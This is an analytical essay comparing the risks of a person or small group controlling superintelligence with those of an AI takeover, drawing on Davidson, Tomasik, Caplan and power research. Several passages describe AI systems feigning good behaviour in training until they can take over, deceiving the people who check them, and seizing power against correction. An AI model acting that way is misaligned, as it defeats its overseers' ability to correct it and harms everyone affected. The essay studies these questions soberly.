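| Loss of belief | Future leaders learned from freer societies and lost faith in their own | World government, with no other society left for comparison |

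Rulers have long tried to solve the problem of succession, without much success. 80,000 Hours mentions Chinese emperors who took immortality elixirs that were probably toxic, and Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan, whose government spent millions on life extension work that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. An AI could keep a ruler's regime going after his death. He could give it control of the army, the surveillance system and the country's cyber defences, and error-correcting techniques could keep its goals the same for as long as it ran.

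Durable rule need not be cruel. The controller who freezes Earth in comfort would be as permanent as any tyrant. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism*, an Econlib book-club commentary, Caplan himself argues that later generations of dictators are generally a big improvement on the first, because stable regimes attract cautious, slightly squeamish opportunists. After two generations, he says, these opportunists vastly outnumber the bloodthirsty believers. He adds that plenty of hereditary dictators are awful, but that they are the most likely to give up power peacefully.

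That is some comfort about ordinary dictatorships, but they become milder because the people at the top are replaced. Technology that kept a founder alive forever, or an AI that enforced his wishes forever, would make his regime last and stop that process. One reader of Caplan's 2005 excerpts called mortality a mercy because it limits how much evil one person can do.

Another reader suggested a reason for hope that doesn't depend on succession. Despots justify extraordinary powers by pointing to a foreign enemy, and a world government would have none. Herd's argument about security is similar. But a third reader pointed out that the subjects of a world government would also have nowhere to escape to. And a ruler who needs an enemy can find one at home, as the regimes in Caplan's chapter did when they treated people as enemies solely because of their parentage.

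### What Caplan's 5% measures

In another post (Econlib, 2008), Caplan quotes his chapter's estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He describes the figure as guesswork and calls it unconditional, meaning that it rests on everything he knew and doesn't assume that any particular thing happens first.

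It is tempting to set this 5% beside Herd's 1–10%, but the two describe different events. Herd assumes that a powerful person already controls a superintelligence. Caplan's figure covers every possible route to a world totalitarian state and also every future in which nobody unites the world at all. If C is the event that one person or a small group gains such control within the thousand years, and W is Caplan's event, then:

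P(W) = P(C) × P(W given C) + P(not C) × P(W given not C)

Since neither term can be negative, P(W given C) can't exceed 5% divided by P(C). If C has a 50% chance, W has at most a 10% chance given C. If C has a 10% chance, the maximum is 50%, and if C has a chance of 5% or less, Caplan's figure sets no maximum. In 2008 he wrote that of the threats in the book, which included AI, only nuclear war gave him pause. Someone who thought an AI-backed singleton very unlikely could give the same 5% estimate and still expect one to turn totalitarian if it arose.

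His event also differs from a very bad outcome as defined here. A totalitarian government might last twelve centuries and then fall, which would be horrific but not permanent. A ruler who let most of humanity starve through indifference might not count as totalitarian.

In *Stable totalitarianism*, a version of its article posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, 80,000 Hours gives a lower estimate of the risk, below 1% over roughly the next century, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. One input is a 5% chance that a would-be eternal dictator succeeds, given that success is possible and that he tries. 80,000 Hours says it chose this low figure partly because it expects the rest of the world to resist.

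That reason no longer applies in the settled period, when by definition nobody is left who can resist. 80,000 Hours' estimate is low in large part because gaining and keeping control of the world is difficult, but S assumes the controller has already done so. An estimate of S would have to start from what the controller does afterwards, and neither calculation isolates that.

Caplan is pessimistic, but he says he has never lost a night's sleep over world totalitarianism and that readers frightened by his chapter are taking him too seriously. He warns that exaggerated fears of other disasters could become an excuse for a world government, which might then turn totalitarian. A proposal to put superintelligence under one controller to prevent catastrophe would be the kind he had in mind.

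### Preferring extinction to today's rulers

Some people distrust human rulers so much that they would rather take their chances with a disobedient machine. In one online discussion, a commenter put the chance of avoiding doom at about one in six if anybody builds superintelligence, and assigned nearly all of that to a future in which AI keeps humans as pets. The commenter thought controlling such a system was impossible, but said that if it were possible, the people in charge would be "the same sorts of people" who had been friends with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein and had no problem with his crimes against children. The commenter would prefer "getting paperclipped" to an AI aligned to that class. The phrase comes from a thought experiment in which an AI with a pointless goal turns everything, including humanity, into paperclips.

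Extinction of that kind has a value of zero, so preferring it means claiming that human control is worse than nothing on average. Suppose human rule leads either to a good future worth G or to a bad one worth −B, and q is the chance of the bad one. Extinction is then better if q × B is greater than (1 − q) × G. If the bad future is as bad as the good one is good, q has to be above one half. If it is ten times as bad, q only has to be above one in eleven, or about 9%, which is within Herd's range. So the commenter may disagree with Herd less about the forecast than about how much weight an eternity of suffering should carry.

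Another commenter compared a superhuman AI with a company head who had total control over one. The commenter thought the AI was likely to kill everybody, but expected the future to be nice if it didn't. In the commenter's view, powerful humans are much less likely to kill everyone else, but are too often comfortable with a world in which "the king lives in paradise" while everyone around him suffers.

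A reply to the first commenter relied on the argument that slight goodwill is enough when kindness requires almost no sacrifice, and guessed that even a leader whom the commenter singled out for distrust would probably produce a very good future. But staying friends with an abuser suggests that a person can ignore suffering when the victims are strangers and the abuser is good company, even if he doesn't enjoy it. A ruler like that may not have the small amount of active goodwill that the reply requires. His own friends would also ask him for favours, and he might give one of them a country to rule even if he never wanted to hurt anybody himself.

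## The case that a human takeover could be worse than an AI takeover

The commenter who would rather be turned into paperclips than ruled by friends of Jeffrey Epstein was reacting to particular people. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues for a milder version of the same preference. He assumes that a takeover of the world happens, and compares one in which a person or small group uses AI to seize power with one in which an AI seizes power for itself. He leans towards thinking the AI takeover would be less bad, but he presents the argument as a rough research note and is openly unsure of its methods and conclusions.

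### Who would actually seize power

Davidson thinks the AI models of early 2025 were kinder, more patient and more honest than most people, and he credits their training. Evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, and people keep learning selfish habits because nobody else can see their thoughts. Developers, by contrast, can watch a model constantly and reward it only for seeming nice and helpful. He concedes that a superhuman AI might earn some of its rewards by deceiving the people who check its work.

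The relevant comparison is between the human who would seize power and the AI that would, because the average human and the average AI won't take over the world. Davidson first pictures this as two curves showing how good the values of a human or an AI might be. The AI curve has a higher average because developers will try to give AIs good values, but it is also much wider because nobody knows what future AIs will want. A line marks how bad a human's or an AI's values must be before they seize power. Only the part of each curve beyond that line matters, and the AI curve extends further into the bad end because it is wider.

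This can reverse the ranking. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human values average 0 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1, while AI values average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and both follow a bell curve. If every human and AI below −2 seizes power and no others do, the humans who seize power average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6. The AIs that take over are therefore worse than the humans who do, even though AIs are better on average.

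Davidson then says the line isn't quite the right way to think about it, because whether someone seizes power depends mostly on how much they respect the law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on their long-term goals. Someone with wonderful goals but no scruples might take over to achieve them. The matching trait in an AI is corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. An AI takeover would be strong evidence that training for corrigibility had failed, but only moderate evidence that the AI had bad values, because training for corrigibility may be hard for reasons unrelated to the AI's values.

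In the example, this means drawing the line through scruples instead of values and asking how closely the two go together. Let ρ be the correlation between them, which is 1 if they always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. If the same fraction of each group seizes power as before, their average values are roughly:

humans: −2.4ρ

AIs: 1 − 4.6ρ

If ρ is the same for both groups, the AIs have the higher average when it is below about 0.45. But Davidson thinks ρ is higher for humans, because he expects the person who seizes power to be self-obsessed and to have "dark triad" traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for one's own ends). If ρ is 0.7 for humans and 0.2 for AIs, the humans average about −1.7 and the AIs about 0.1. So the conclusion depends heavily on two correlations, and nobody can measure the one for AIs because those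 AIs don't exist yet.

Even after this correction, Davidson thinks that assuming a takeover has happened counts against the AI on balance. He still leans towards the AI because he rated it so much better to begin with, and because of two further considerations, cruelty and competence. He calls competence "a very big deal". A human ruler might make a catastrophic mistake over a threat or a commitment, while an AI capable of taking over the world would probably be too clever to make one. But he also says that a human who followed an AI's advice would do just as well, so a controller with a loyal superintelligence would be at a disadvantage here only if he ignored its advice.

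### Strange goals and cruel goals

An AI with goals that no human shares might fill the universe with something worthless, so the future would have a value near zero, as it would after extinction. When a future has negative value, it is usually because somebody wants others to suffer or doesn't mind if they do.

Davidson thinks humans are more likely than AIs to do evil things out of sadism or revenge. An AI with alien values would have no grudges, and developers will try not to reward cruelty in training. A commenter on his LessWrong post, *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, listed other motives people have for hurting each other, including religious dogma, envy, deterrence and ideas about justice. The commenter also observed that making humans suffer doesn't help achieve most goals, so an AI would be unlikely to do it as a means to something else.

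This is a good reason to consider the average value of a takeover separately from the chance of a very bad outcome. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1, and a human takeover has a 91% chance of producing a future worth 0.3 and a 9% chance of one worth −1. Suppose also that an AI takeover has a 90% chance of producing a future worth 0, a 9% chance of one worth 0.5 and a 1% chance of one worth −1. The human takeover is better on average, at 0.18 against 0.04, though it is nine times as likely to be very bad. If the worst futures are worth −10 instead, the AI takeover is better on average, at −0.06 against −0.63.

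*Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (Habryka, 2026) makes the most direct case for the human side. "CEV" stands for coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what someone would want if they knew more, were wiser and had time to think. Habryka would rather have a tyrant's considered values shape the universe than those of a current language model left to develop on its own. He accepts that a ruler might torture his enemies forever, but argues that even a ruler with thousands of enemies could confine their torment to Earth while people flourished everywhere else. For the suffering to outweigh the good, the ruler would have to create enormous numbers of new victims, and Habryka thinks very few people would want that.

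Commenters thought such people were less rare. One compared them to people who post flashing images on forums for epileptics because they find it funny, and could imagine someone like that making a trillion copies of Bob for the same reason. Another questioned whether there would be enough flourishing to outweigh Bob's torture. A selfish ruler might store the resources of the cosmos to prolong his own life instead of building a civilisation across it, and the people he terrorised could then be a large share of everyone alive.

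I think that objection is better, because it requires only that the ruler be selfish in an ordinary way and want to dominate other people, not that the ruler have unusual tastes. Still, a few thousand victims in a small court would not be suffering on an astronomical scale. Such a future would be very bad in the sense used here only if their suffering outweighed whatever good the court contained.

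### Doubts about the AI's values

Most objections on LessWrong concerned Davidson's optimism about AI. One commenter argued that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns rewards and keeps the AI safe until it can take over. Developers could then infer nothing about its goals from its kindness. This commenter already expects such an AI to have more or less random goals, so learning that it had taken over would hardly change that expectation.

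Another commenter thought Davidson would be right if developers kept training models mainly on human text, with a little feedback about good behaviour. But developers were moving towards much heavier reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches to a task and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The commenter expected this shift to make alignment harder and any AI takeover worse.

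Davidson makes a similar concession in his note. He expects future models to spend most of this training on games, software and AI research, scored automatically. That could teach them to make progress minute by minute, use resources well and avoid anything the task doesn't require. An AI with those drives might use the future for something almost worthless to humans, though he expects some of its training in kindness to survive. He suggests training coding models in simulated companies, where they would deal with colleagues and customers, and where people would sometimes grade their behavior.

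A third objection was that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended. The thread's example is a system that was supposed to identify tumours but learned to identify measuring rulers instead. Someone replied that this shows AIs may not care about what we tell them to, which is different from caring about things we can't understand. The objector accepted the distinction and said that the goals of more complex systems would probably be harder to put into human terms, but called this an intuition.

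These objections are much stronger reasons to think that an AI would waste the future than that it would be cruel, so they weaken Davidson's claim about average value more than his claim about sadism and revenge.

The same objector argued that an AI takeover is much more likely to cause human extinction, because almost no competent human wants that. Another commenter replied that Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone with an AI he preferred. The objector answered that people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, and doubted that AI companions would satisfy them. But a ruler who keeps people alive because he enjoys their fear would be worse than one who has no use for them.

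Others thought humanity could recover more easily from a human takeover than from an AI takeover, because a human ruler can die or change his mind. Someone replied that the ruler would ask his superintelligence how to secure his power. One reader said the text of Davidson's argument, unlike its title, left him thinking that a human takeover would be better in expectation than an AI takeover, with significant uncertainty.

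### Tomasik's 52%

In *Summary of My Beliefs and Values on Big Questions*, Tomasik gives a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would result in less suffering than uncontrolled AGI in expectation, meaning on average across the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood. He warns that most of the numbers on his list are quick intuitive guesses. He cares mainly about preventing extreme suffering, and this comparison leaves out happiness.

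He gives his reasons in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), which he last updated in 2019. There he assigns scores, which he describes as made up, to the sources of suffering in each kind of future. A negative score means more suffering:

| Source | Uncontrolled AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Digital workers and subroutines that can suffer | −20 | −30 |
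| Experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Bizarre or extreme projects | −10 | none given |
| Wild or simulated nature | none given | −3.2 |
| Simulations that people value for their own sake | none given | −100 |
| Sadists with computing power | none given | −15 |
| Expanding the physical universe, if that is possible | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | none given | +50 |
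| Sum | −210 | −228.2 |

In Tomasik's analysis, human empathy makes experiments less cruel, but humans also want far more conscious minds to exist than a paperclip-maker would. Some of those minds might suffer in violent games or in simulations that nobody had thought through. The sums come out slightly against human control, although his 52% figure is slightly in favour of it. He says the analysis has huge error bars, so neither margin means much. He notes, for example, that an AI trying to minimise something might want to shrink the universe, which would change one figure from −100 to about +50. That change is eight times the gap between the two sums.

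Tomasik also worries about near misses, in which developers give an AI almost the right values and then lose control of it. Such an AI might create vast numbers of simulated humans who were slightly wrong and suffered from mental disorders. An AI with random goals would have no reason to create anything like a human, and people who kept control could notice the problem and fix it. A LessWrong commenter had argued, as a point in favour of AI takeovers, that some would happen when alignment had only just failed, leaving the AI with some human values. By Tomasik's reasoning, those takeovers might involve the most suffering.

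The 52% isn't a probability of disaster, and neither is the remaining 48%. The figure is consistent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of enormous suffering under both kinds of control, or with a nine-in-ten chance under both. It also covers every kind of human control, including control by democratic governments. The score of −15 for sadists is for a future in which some sadists have access to computers, and the score would presumably be much worse if a sadist controlled everything.

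In *My beliefs, updated*, Stafforini gives only 5% to almost the same proposition, because he thinks uncontrolled AGI would probably cause no suffering at all, while human-controlled AGI would cause some. He also thinks it quite unlikely that suffering will outweigh happiness in the future, so he can be nearly certain that human control means more suffering and still expect human control to go well.

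The two men disagree mainly about whether an uncontrolled AI would create minds that suffer. Tomasik's figure is still useful for challenging the assumption that human control is plainly safer. Vinding cites it for this purpose in *Thoughts on AI pause* and says there is no clear consensus on which kind of control carries the greater risk of astronomical suffering.

### The chance that the controller is malevolent

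Estimating the risk from a human controller requires a different calculation. Let b be the share of people who are dangerously malevolent, and let r be how many times likelier such a person is than anybody else to gain sole control. The chance that the controller is malevolent is then:

rb / (rb + 1 − b)

If 1% of people are malevolent and they have three times the usual chance of gaining control, the result is about 3%. At ten times it is about 9%, and at thirty times about 23%. The table adds a lower and a higher starting share:

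| Share of the population | 3 times likelier | 10 times likelier | 30 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 4.5% | 12% | 32% | 59% |

These are the chances of getting a malevolent ruler, who would not necessarily produce a very bad outcome. If half of such rulers did, the middle figure of 9% would add between four and five percentage points to S.

The 4.5% comes from *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021), which combined 15 studies covering 11,497 adults. Rates were higher among men than women, and higher in samples from organisations than among students or the wider community. They also depended on the instrument used. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (2022) mentions earlier figures of 6%, 12% and 21% for some studies and groups.

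The rate of psychopathy is a poor substitute for the rate of sadism, though. Althaus and Baumann, in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), describe psychopathy as a mixture of boldness, callousness, impulsiveness and a lack of empathy and guilt. They treat sadism, or taking pleasure in other people's pain, as a separate trait, and add it to the dark triad to make a "dark tetrad". They call people "malevolent" if they clearly show highly elevated levels of at least some of the four traits. Many callous people would have no interest in tormenting anyone, so 4.5% is probably too high for sadists. A callous ruler could still allow terrible suffering through neglect.

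Estimates of how many people would be cruel even in complete safety are guesses. *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* (2026) suggests that between 5% and 50% of people value others' suffering for its own sake. A commenter there guessed that about 1% have more sadism than empathy, but that the risk of such a ruler is about 10% because psychopaths are better at gaining power, which corresponds to an r of 11. Another commenter thought 5–50% might be right for people who would take revenge on particular enemies, but put the share who would want large-scale suffering below 5%.

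There is even less evidence about r. Althaus and Baumann list dictators who showed malevolent traits, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Saddam Hussein and Pol Pot. Hitler had the 1944 plotters hanged with piano wire and, according to Albert Speer, watched the film of it repeatedly. But a list of the worst rulers doesn't show how common such people are among rulers in general. Althaus and Baumann also mention autocrats who enacted relatively beneficial policies, such as Lee Kuan Yew and Mikhail Gorbachev, and warn that historians may look harder for malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

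They cite research on business, military and political leaders, and say that people with these traits "might even be overrepresented" in such positions. They suggest that narcissists and Machiavellians are often obsessed with power and may be better at getting it. This supports an r above 1 but doesn't show whether it is 2 or 30. Findings about managers would be hard to apply anyway, because becoming a manager selects for ruthlessness much less strongly than taking over the world does.

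Using different tests for leaders and the public could also inflate r. If one test classified 21% of leaders as psychopaths and a stricter test classified 1% of the public, the comparison would imply an r of about 26, even if psychopathy were equally common in both groups.

People disagree about whether cruelty helps people gain power. *Many individual cevs are probably quite bad* argues that anyone rising to power often has to choose between hurting somebody and losing an opportunity, which puts kind people at a disadvantage. A commenter replied that being willing to hurt people isn't the same as enjoying it, and that a sadist who wastes effort on hurting rivals may get a bad reputation and lose allies. The commenter accepted that sadists may seek out powerful positions because they can be cruel there. It is therefore easier to argue that the pursuit of power selects for callousness than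 that it selects for sadism.

Habryka thinks most of the "bits" of selection for powerful positions select for competence and few select for evil. One bit halves the field, so choosing one person from eight billion takes about 33 bits. Making malevolent people ten times as likely as others to be chosen takes just over three bits, and thirty times as likely takes about five. So even if Habryka is right that selection is overwhelmingly for competence, a malevolent controller could still be a serious risk.

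How the controller gained power would also affect r. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that if companies failed to protect their models from theft, the controller might be someone willing and able to rob a large company or a government. With good security, the people in a position to take control would probably be better.

### Five controllers instead of one

Suppose that five people share control, decide by majority, and each have an independent 10% chance of being malevolent. The chance that at least three of them are malevolent is:

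10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

That is about 0.9%, less than a tenth of the risk from a single controller. The group also doesn't need many good people to do well. *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* suggests that good members would choose what is good for everyone, while selfish ones might not care as long as they were left alone.

But five people who seize the world together are unlikely to be an independent sample. They might all have survived the same purge, or the leader might have chosen them because they would follow orders that decent people refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the group came to power ruthlessly, and that each member has a 55% chance of being malevolent if it did and a 5% chance if it did not. Each member's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of a malevolent majority rises to about 6%. If the leader picks only people like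 himself, it rises to 10%, the same as if he ruled alone.

The majority rule also has to hold. Even if the members are independent, there is about a 41% chance that at least one of the five is malevolent. If that member could frighten the others into obedience, or get the superintelligence to follow that member alone, a group of five would be about four times as likely as a single ruler to end up under malevolent control.

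## What power does to those who hold it

Lord Acton wrote more than a century ago that power tends to corrupt, and that absolute power corrupts absolutely. Herd accepts that power and bad behaviour have gone together in history, but he blames danger and competition, not power itself.

The corruption hypothesis is that controlling other people makes a person worse, because he comes to feel entitled and stops noticing what happens to them. The insecurity hypothesis is that fear and rivalry make him worse. Most powerful people in the past had both control and enemies, so examples of cruel rulers fit both hypotheses equally well.

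Acton and Herd predict different things about a ruler who becomes safer while keeping all his power. If Acton was right, the ruler will treat people at least as badly as before, and perhaps worse, since fear of the consequences no longer restrains him. If Herd is right, he will treat them better. A good test is how he treats people who could never have threatened him, such as his servants or prisoners. Purges and secret police are a poor test, because a safe ruler has less use for them whether or not his character has changed.

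### Power as freedom from restraint

The best-known psychological theory of power doesn't clearly favour either side. In *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003) argue that power brings rewards and freedom, which make people pursue what they want, and that people with little power face more threats, punishment and social constraint, which make them hold back. The theory therefore links power with good moods, attention to rewards, automatic thinking and disinhibited behaviour.

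On this theory, threats restrain people. A ruler who no longer feared anybody would be happier, as Herd expects, but he would also act more freely on whatever impulses he had. An article in Fair Observer argues that power weakens empathy, compassion and gratitude, and that this leads to abuses. However, the first tests it describes concern social class, and rich people don't necessarily have power over others.

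If power mainly removes restraint, its effect should depend on the person. DeCelles and colleagues tested this in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They measured "moral identity", meaning how important it is to someone to have traits such as fairness and kindness. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts* gives the samples as 173 working adults and 102 undergraduates. Some participants wrote about a time they had felt powerful, and others about an ordinary day. The undergraduates could then take up to ten points each from a shared pool of 500, and each point they took improved their chance of winning $100.

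Feeling powerful made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and less aware of the moral side of a situation. It had the opposite effects on people with a strong moral identity. The survey of working adults showed the same pattern for selfishness. A research review, *Interpersonal Power* (2013), likewise concludes that power usually creates a sense of entitlement, but that individual differences may determine whether power does good or harm.

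Other findings suggest that the influence of character is easily disrupted. The experiments in *Does Power Magnify the Expression of Dispositions?* indicate that powerful people follow their dispositions more closely only when nothing has suggested a different idea to them. Culture may also matter. Nautilus describes research in which feeling powerful made European Americans more selfish and Asian Americans less so.

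This is more favorable to Herd than Acton's rule would be, because a decent ruler might become more decent. But a callous ruler would become worse, so the total risk would depend even more on who wins the struggle for control.

### Leaders who had nothing to fear

Writing about a powerful moment is very different from having power. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues gave students at a Swiss business school real control over other people's money. Each leader chose how to split points, later exchanged for cash, with one or more followers. The followers could do nothing about the split and everyone was anonymous, so the leaders were about as secure as an experiment can make anyone.

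The first study had 478 participants, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader made one decision. The default paid the leader slightly more than the follower, and another option evened out the payments. The "antisocial" option paid the leader more but cost the followers more than the leader gained. Some leaders also had a fourth option that was much more profitable and much more harmful. The estimated chance that a leader would choose one of the two antisocial options rose with both kinds of power:

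| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

The second study, of 240 students, followed 168 leaders through fifteen decisions. Beforehand, the participants voted on what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the antisocial option. All the leaders started with one follower and three options. The experimenters gave 72 of them, picked at random, two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth.

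Among leaders who had not endorsed the antisocial option, 47% of those with low power never chose it in the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those with high power. The estimated chance that a high-power leader would choose antisocially in all five decisions of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%. The estimate for low-power leaders stayed between 13% and 15%.

Leaders who scored high on a personality test of honesty behaved better at the start, but power increased their antisocial choices about as much as it did for others. This result is more discouraging than the one on moral identity, and I'd give it more weight because the leaders had actual control. The estimated effect of power was more than twice as large for leaders with testosterone well above average as for those well below. Mead (2018) proposes that narcissism, especially a sense of entitlement, may be the link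 between power and this sort of abuse.

So safety alone doesn't make people generous. Still, the experiments changed more than the amount of power, and much of what looks like corruption could be ordinary temptation. For every 10 points a leader gained, a single follower lost 12, but three followers lost only 4 each. A leader with three followers may have found it easier to take the money because nobody lost very much. The fourth option also tripled a leader's maximum gain, from 50 points to 150. In the second study, antisocial choices rose most clearly when this option appeared, while the effect of extra followers alone fell just short of statistical significance.

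The model that Bendahan and colleagues use shows why this matters for a ruler with a superintelligence. In slightly simplified notation, a leader's satisfaction is:

U = L + l·x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

The leader starts with L and gains l from each further step he takes in taking from others. The variable x is how far he goes, and n is the furthest that social norms allow. Each step beyond n causes him some guilt or discomfort, c(p), which shrinks as his power p grows. He breaks the norm when l is greater than c(p).

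For a ruler who can already have anything he wants, the material part of the temptation l is close to zero. But if power weakens his conscience c(p), that conscience may be close to zero too. Herd's optimism is justified only if temptation shrinks faster than conscience. That seems likely for the temptation of money, but much less likely for the pleasure of being obeyed.

### Power without respect

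Cruelty that brings no profit is closer to what people fear from an absolute ruler. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012) studied a mild form of it in *The destructive nature of power without status*. They told 213 undergraduates that they were working with a partner in a virtual consulting firm. Some had the admired role of "Idea Producer", while others had the role of "Worker" and read that other students looked down on it.

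Every participant chose tasks that the partner had to perform to enter a draw for $50. Five of the ten available tasks were demeaning, such as barking like a dog or saying "I am filthy" five times. In the low-power condition, but not the high-power one, a partner who disliked the tasks could remove the participant from the draw. The experiment therefore varied safety from retaliation along with power.

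People who had power but no respect chose 1.12 demeaning tasks on average, while those who had both chose 0.67 and were no crueller than people whose partners could retaliate. This counts against the simplest form of the corruption hypothesis, since power and safety from retaliation did no visible harm unless people also felt looked down on. But the difference between powerful people with and without respect is less than half a task, and the statistical evidence for it isn't strong.

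A later article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2016) describes follow-up research that found the same danger in organisations, where people with power but little status are at risk of treating others rudely. An absolute ruler could easily be in that position if he knew that most of humanity regarded him as a thief. Fast and colleagues suggest that flattery or respect might soothe people who have power without status. If so, the honest criticism that Herd hopes will improve a ruler could make an insecure man vindictive, at least for a while, even though nobody could harm him.

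### From the laboratory to a lifetime

Many studies of power depend on a writing exercise. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes an early example from 2003, in which half of 66 participants recalled having power over someone and the other half recalled someone having power over them. Researchers later questioned whether the effects of such exercises could be replicated. In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues found in four experiments that the effects shrank or even reversed when people had trouble remembering a suitable episode. This weakens the laboratory evidence for the finding on moral identity, which came from the same kind of exercise.

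Related research on "power posing", the idea that an expansive posture changes how people feel and act, has held up less well. FORRT's *Power Posing* reports a meta-analysis of 88 studies with 9,779 participants. Posture affected people's reports of how powerful they felt, but it had no reliable effect on their physiology, and the apparent effects on behaviour were probably inflated because journals prefer to publish positive results.

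Small samples are an older problem. David Kipnis's well-known 1972 experiment had only 28 business students playing supervisors, according to *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013). *Notes on the Psychology of Power* warns that studies in this field generally use few, unrepresentative participants and change their power only slightly. Some research also points the other way. For example, *Powerlessness Also Corrupts* found that people with less power tell more lies to promote themselves.

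Field research lasts a little longer. Foulk describes an experiment in which 108 managers and leaders did something designed to make them feel powerful on five of ten workdays. He writes that abusive leaders cause suffering for themselves as well as their employees. A ruler might learn from his own suffering, but he could also ask his superintelligence to remove it.

Ten workdays is still a very short time compared with a century of absolute rule. Students who felt powerful for an hour were still subject to the law and to their friends' opinions. Nobody in these experiments built a life around being obeyed, or had the years of reflection in which Herd expects a ruler to improve. The results show that ordinary people will break a rule they have just endorsed when they benefit and nobody can punish them, but they can't show whether the effect would grow, level off or disappear over decades.

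### How safe autocrats have been

Historical rulers held much greater power for longer periods, but they weren't assigned it at random. Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examines 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, in coups. Popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratise removed 30, assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

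This supports Herd's claim that autocrats live with real danger, and suggests they have most to fear from their own generals and colleagues. But the figures leave out rulers who died naturally or left office according to the rules, so they don't show how likely a typical autocrat is to be overthrown. Svolik also describes "established" autocrats, who have so much power that their allies can no longer credibly threaten to remove them. If the insecurity hypothesis is right, these rulers should be kinder than other autocrats.

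Francisco Franco partly fits the idea that rulers kill less once they are secure. His regime executed tens of thousands of people during and soon after the Spanish Civil War, and far fewer once it was secure. Stalin doesn't fit, because he had defeated his main rivals in the party by the end of the 1920s, yet his secret police recorded roughly 680,000 executions in 1937 and 1938. Some historians think he feared that hidden enemies would betray him in the coming war. If they are right, the terror did come from insecurity, but a ruler can still feel insecure years after defeating his actual rivals.

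Larger comparisons are difficult for the same reason. *Personalization of Power and Repression in Dictatorships* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that repression increases as a dictator concentrates power in his own hands. This is evidence against the view that power is harmless. But a dictator who has pushed aside his colleagues may have made enemies of them, and he may expect prison or death if he falls. He has more power and also more to lose, so both hypotheses predict more repression. Falling repression would be ambiguous too, because it could mean that the ruler had already killed or frightened all his opponents.

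Countries rich in oil or minerals are a closer test of what happens when a ruler doesn't need his people's work. In Qatar, the ruling family has used gas and oil income to give citizens free services and well-paid public jobs without taxing their wages. In Equatorial Guinea, Teodoro Obiang had been in power for well over a decade when large oil revenues began in the 1990s. The country soon had one of the highest average incomes in Africa, but much of the population remained poor while his family became very rich.

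The contrast suggests that abundance makes generosity possible but leaves it up to the ruler. Even in Qatar, the generosity didn't extend to migrant workers, who made up most of the population and did most of the hard labour under a system that long tied them to their employers. Oil rulers are also only partly independent, since they still need soldiers, relatives and foreign engineers. Herd could reply that Obiang was never secure, because he has survived coup plots. But if Obiang was worried about a coup, he could have bought a great deal of popularity with a small part of the oil money, and he didn't.

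### Serfs, cattle and famines

In the account of late Russian serfdom that Herd got from AI models, the owners were selfish but rarely sadistic, and exploited their serfs because they needed the income. Historians' work supports the point about income. By emancipation in 1861, nobles had mortgaged about two thirds of their serfs to state lenders, so many nobles were short of money.

But violence was more routine than "rarely sadistic" might suggest. Steven Hoch's *Serfdom and Social Control in Russia* (1986) used the records of one large estate in Tambov province and found that most of the adult male serfs were flogged within about two years. The floggings enforced work and discipline, and the serfs' own household heads helped run the system because it kept younger men under their control. This violence was mostly practical, as Herd says, but it also shows how ordinary violence becomes when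 the people who order it don't suffer from it.

His claim that sadism was rare is harder to check. In 1767 Catherine the Great forbade serfs to petition the monarch against their owners. The most notorious offender, the noblewoman Darya Saltykova, was convicted the following year of killing 38 serfs, after officials had ignored complaints for years. Because serfs had so little access to the courts, nobody can estimate from court records how many owners were like her. The richest families owned tens of thousands of serfs and could have eased the serfs' burden without becoming poor. But few owners used an 1803 law that let them free serfs with land by agreement.

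The Ryazan meat campaign is a much better example for Herd. In 1959 Alexei Larionov, the party chief of Ryazan province, promised to roughly triple the province's meat sales to the state in one year. His officials slaughtered dairy cows and breeding stock, took animals from private households, and bought cattle in other provinces to meet the target. The next year production collapsed, and Larionov killed himself. Nobody wanted this result, and an honest adviser with good forecasts could have prevented it.

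But Khrushchev was partly responsible for the lie. He had promised that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States in meat production, pressed provinces for ambitious pledges, and publicly praised Larionov's. Good information helps a ruler only if he is willing to hear that his favourite project won't work.

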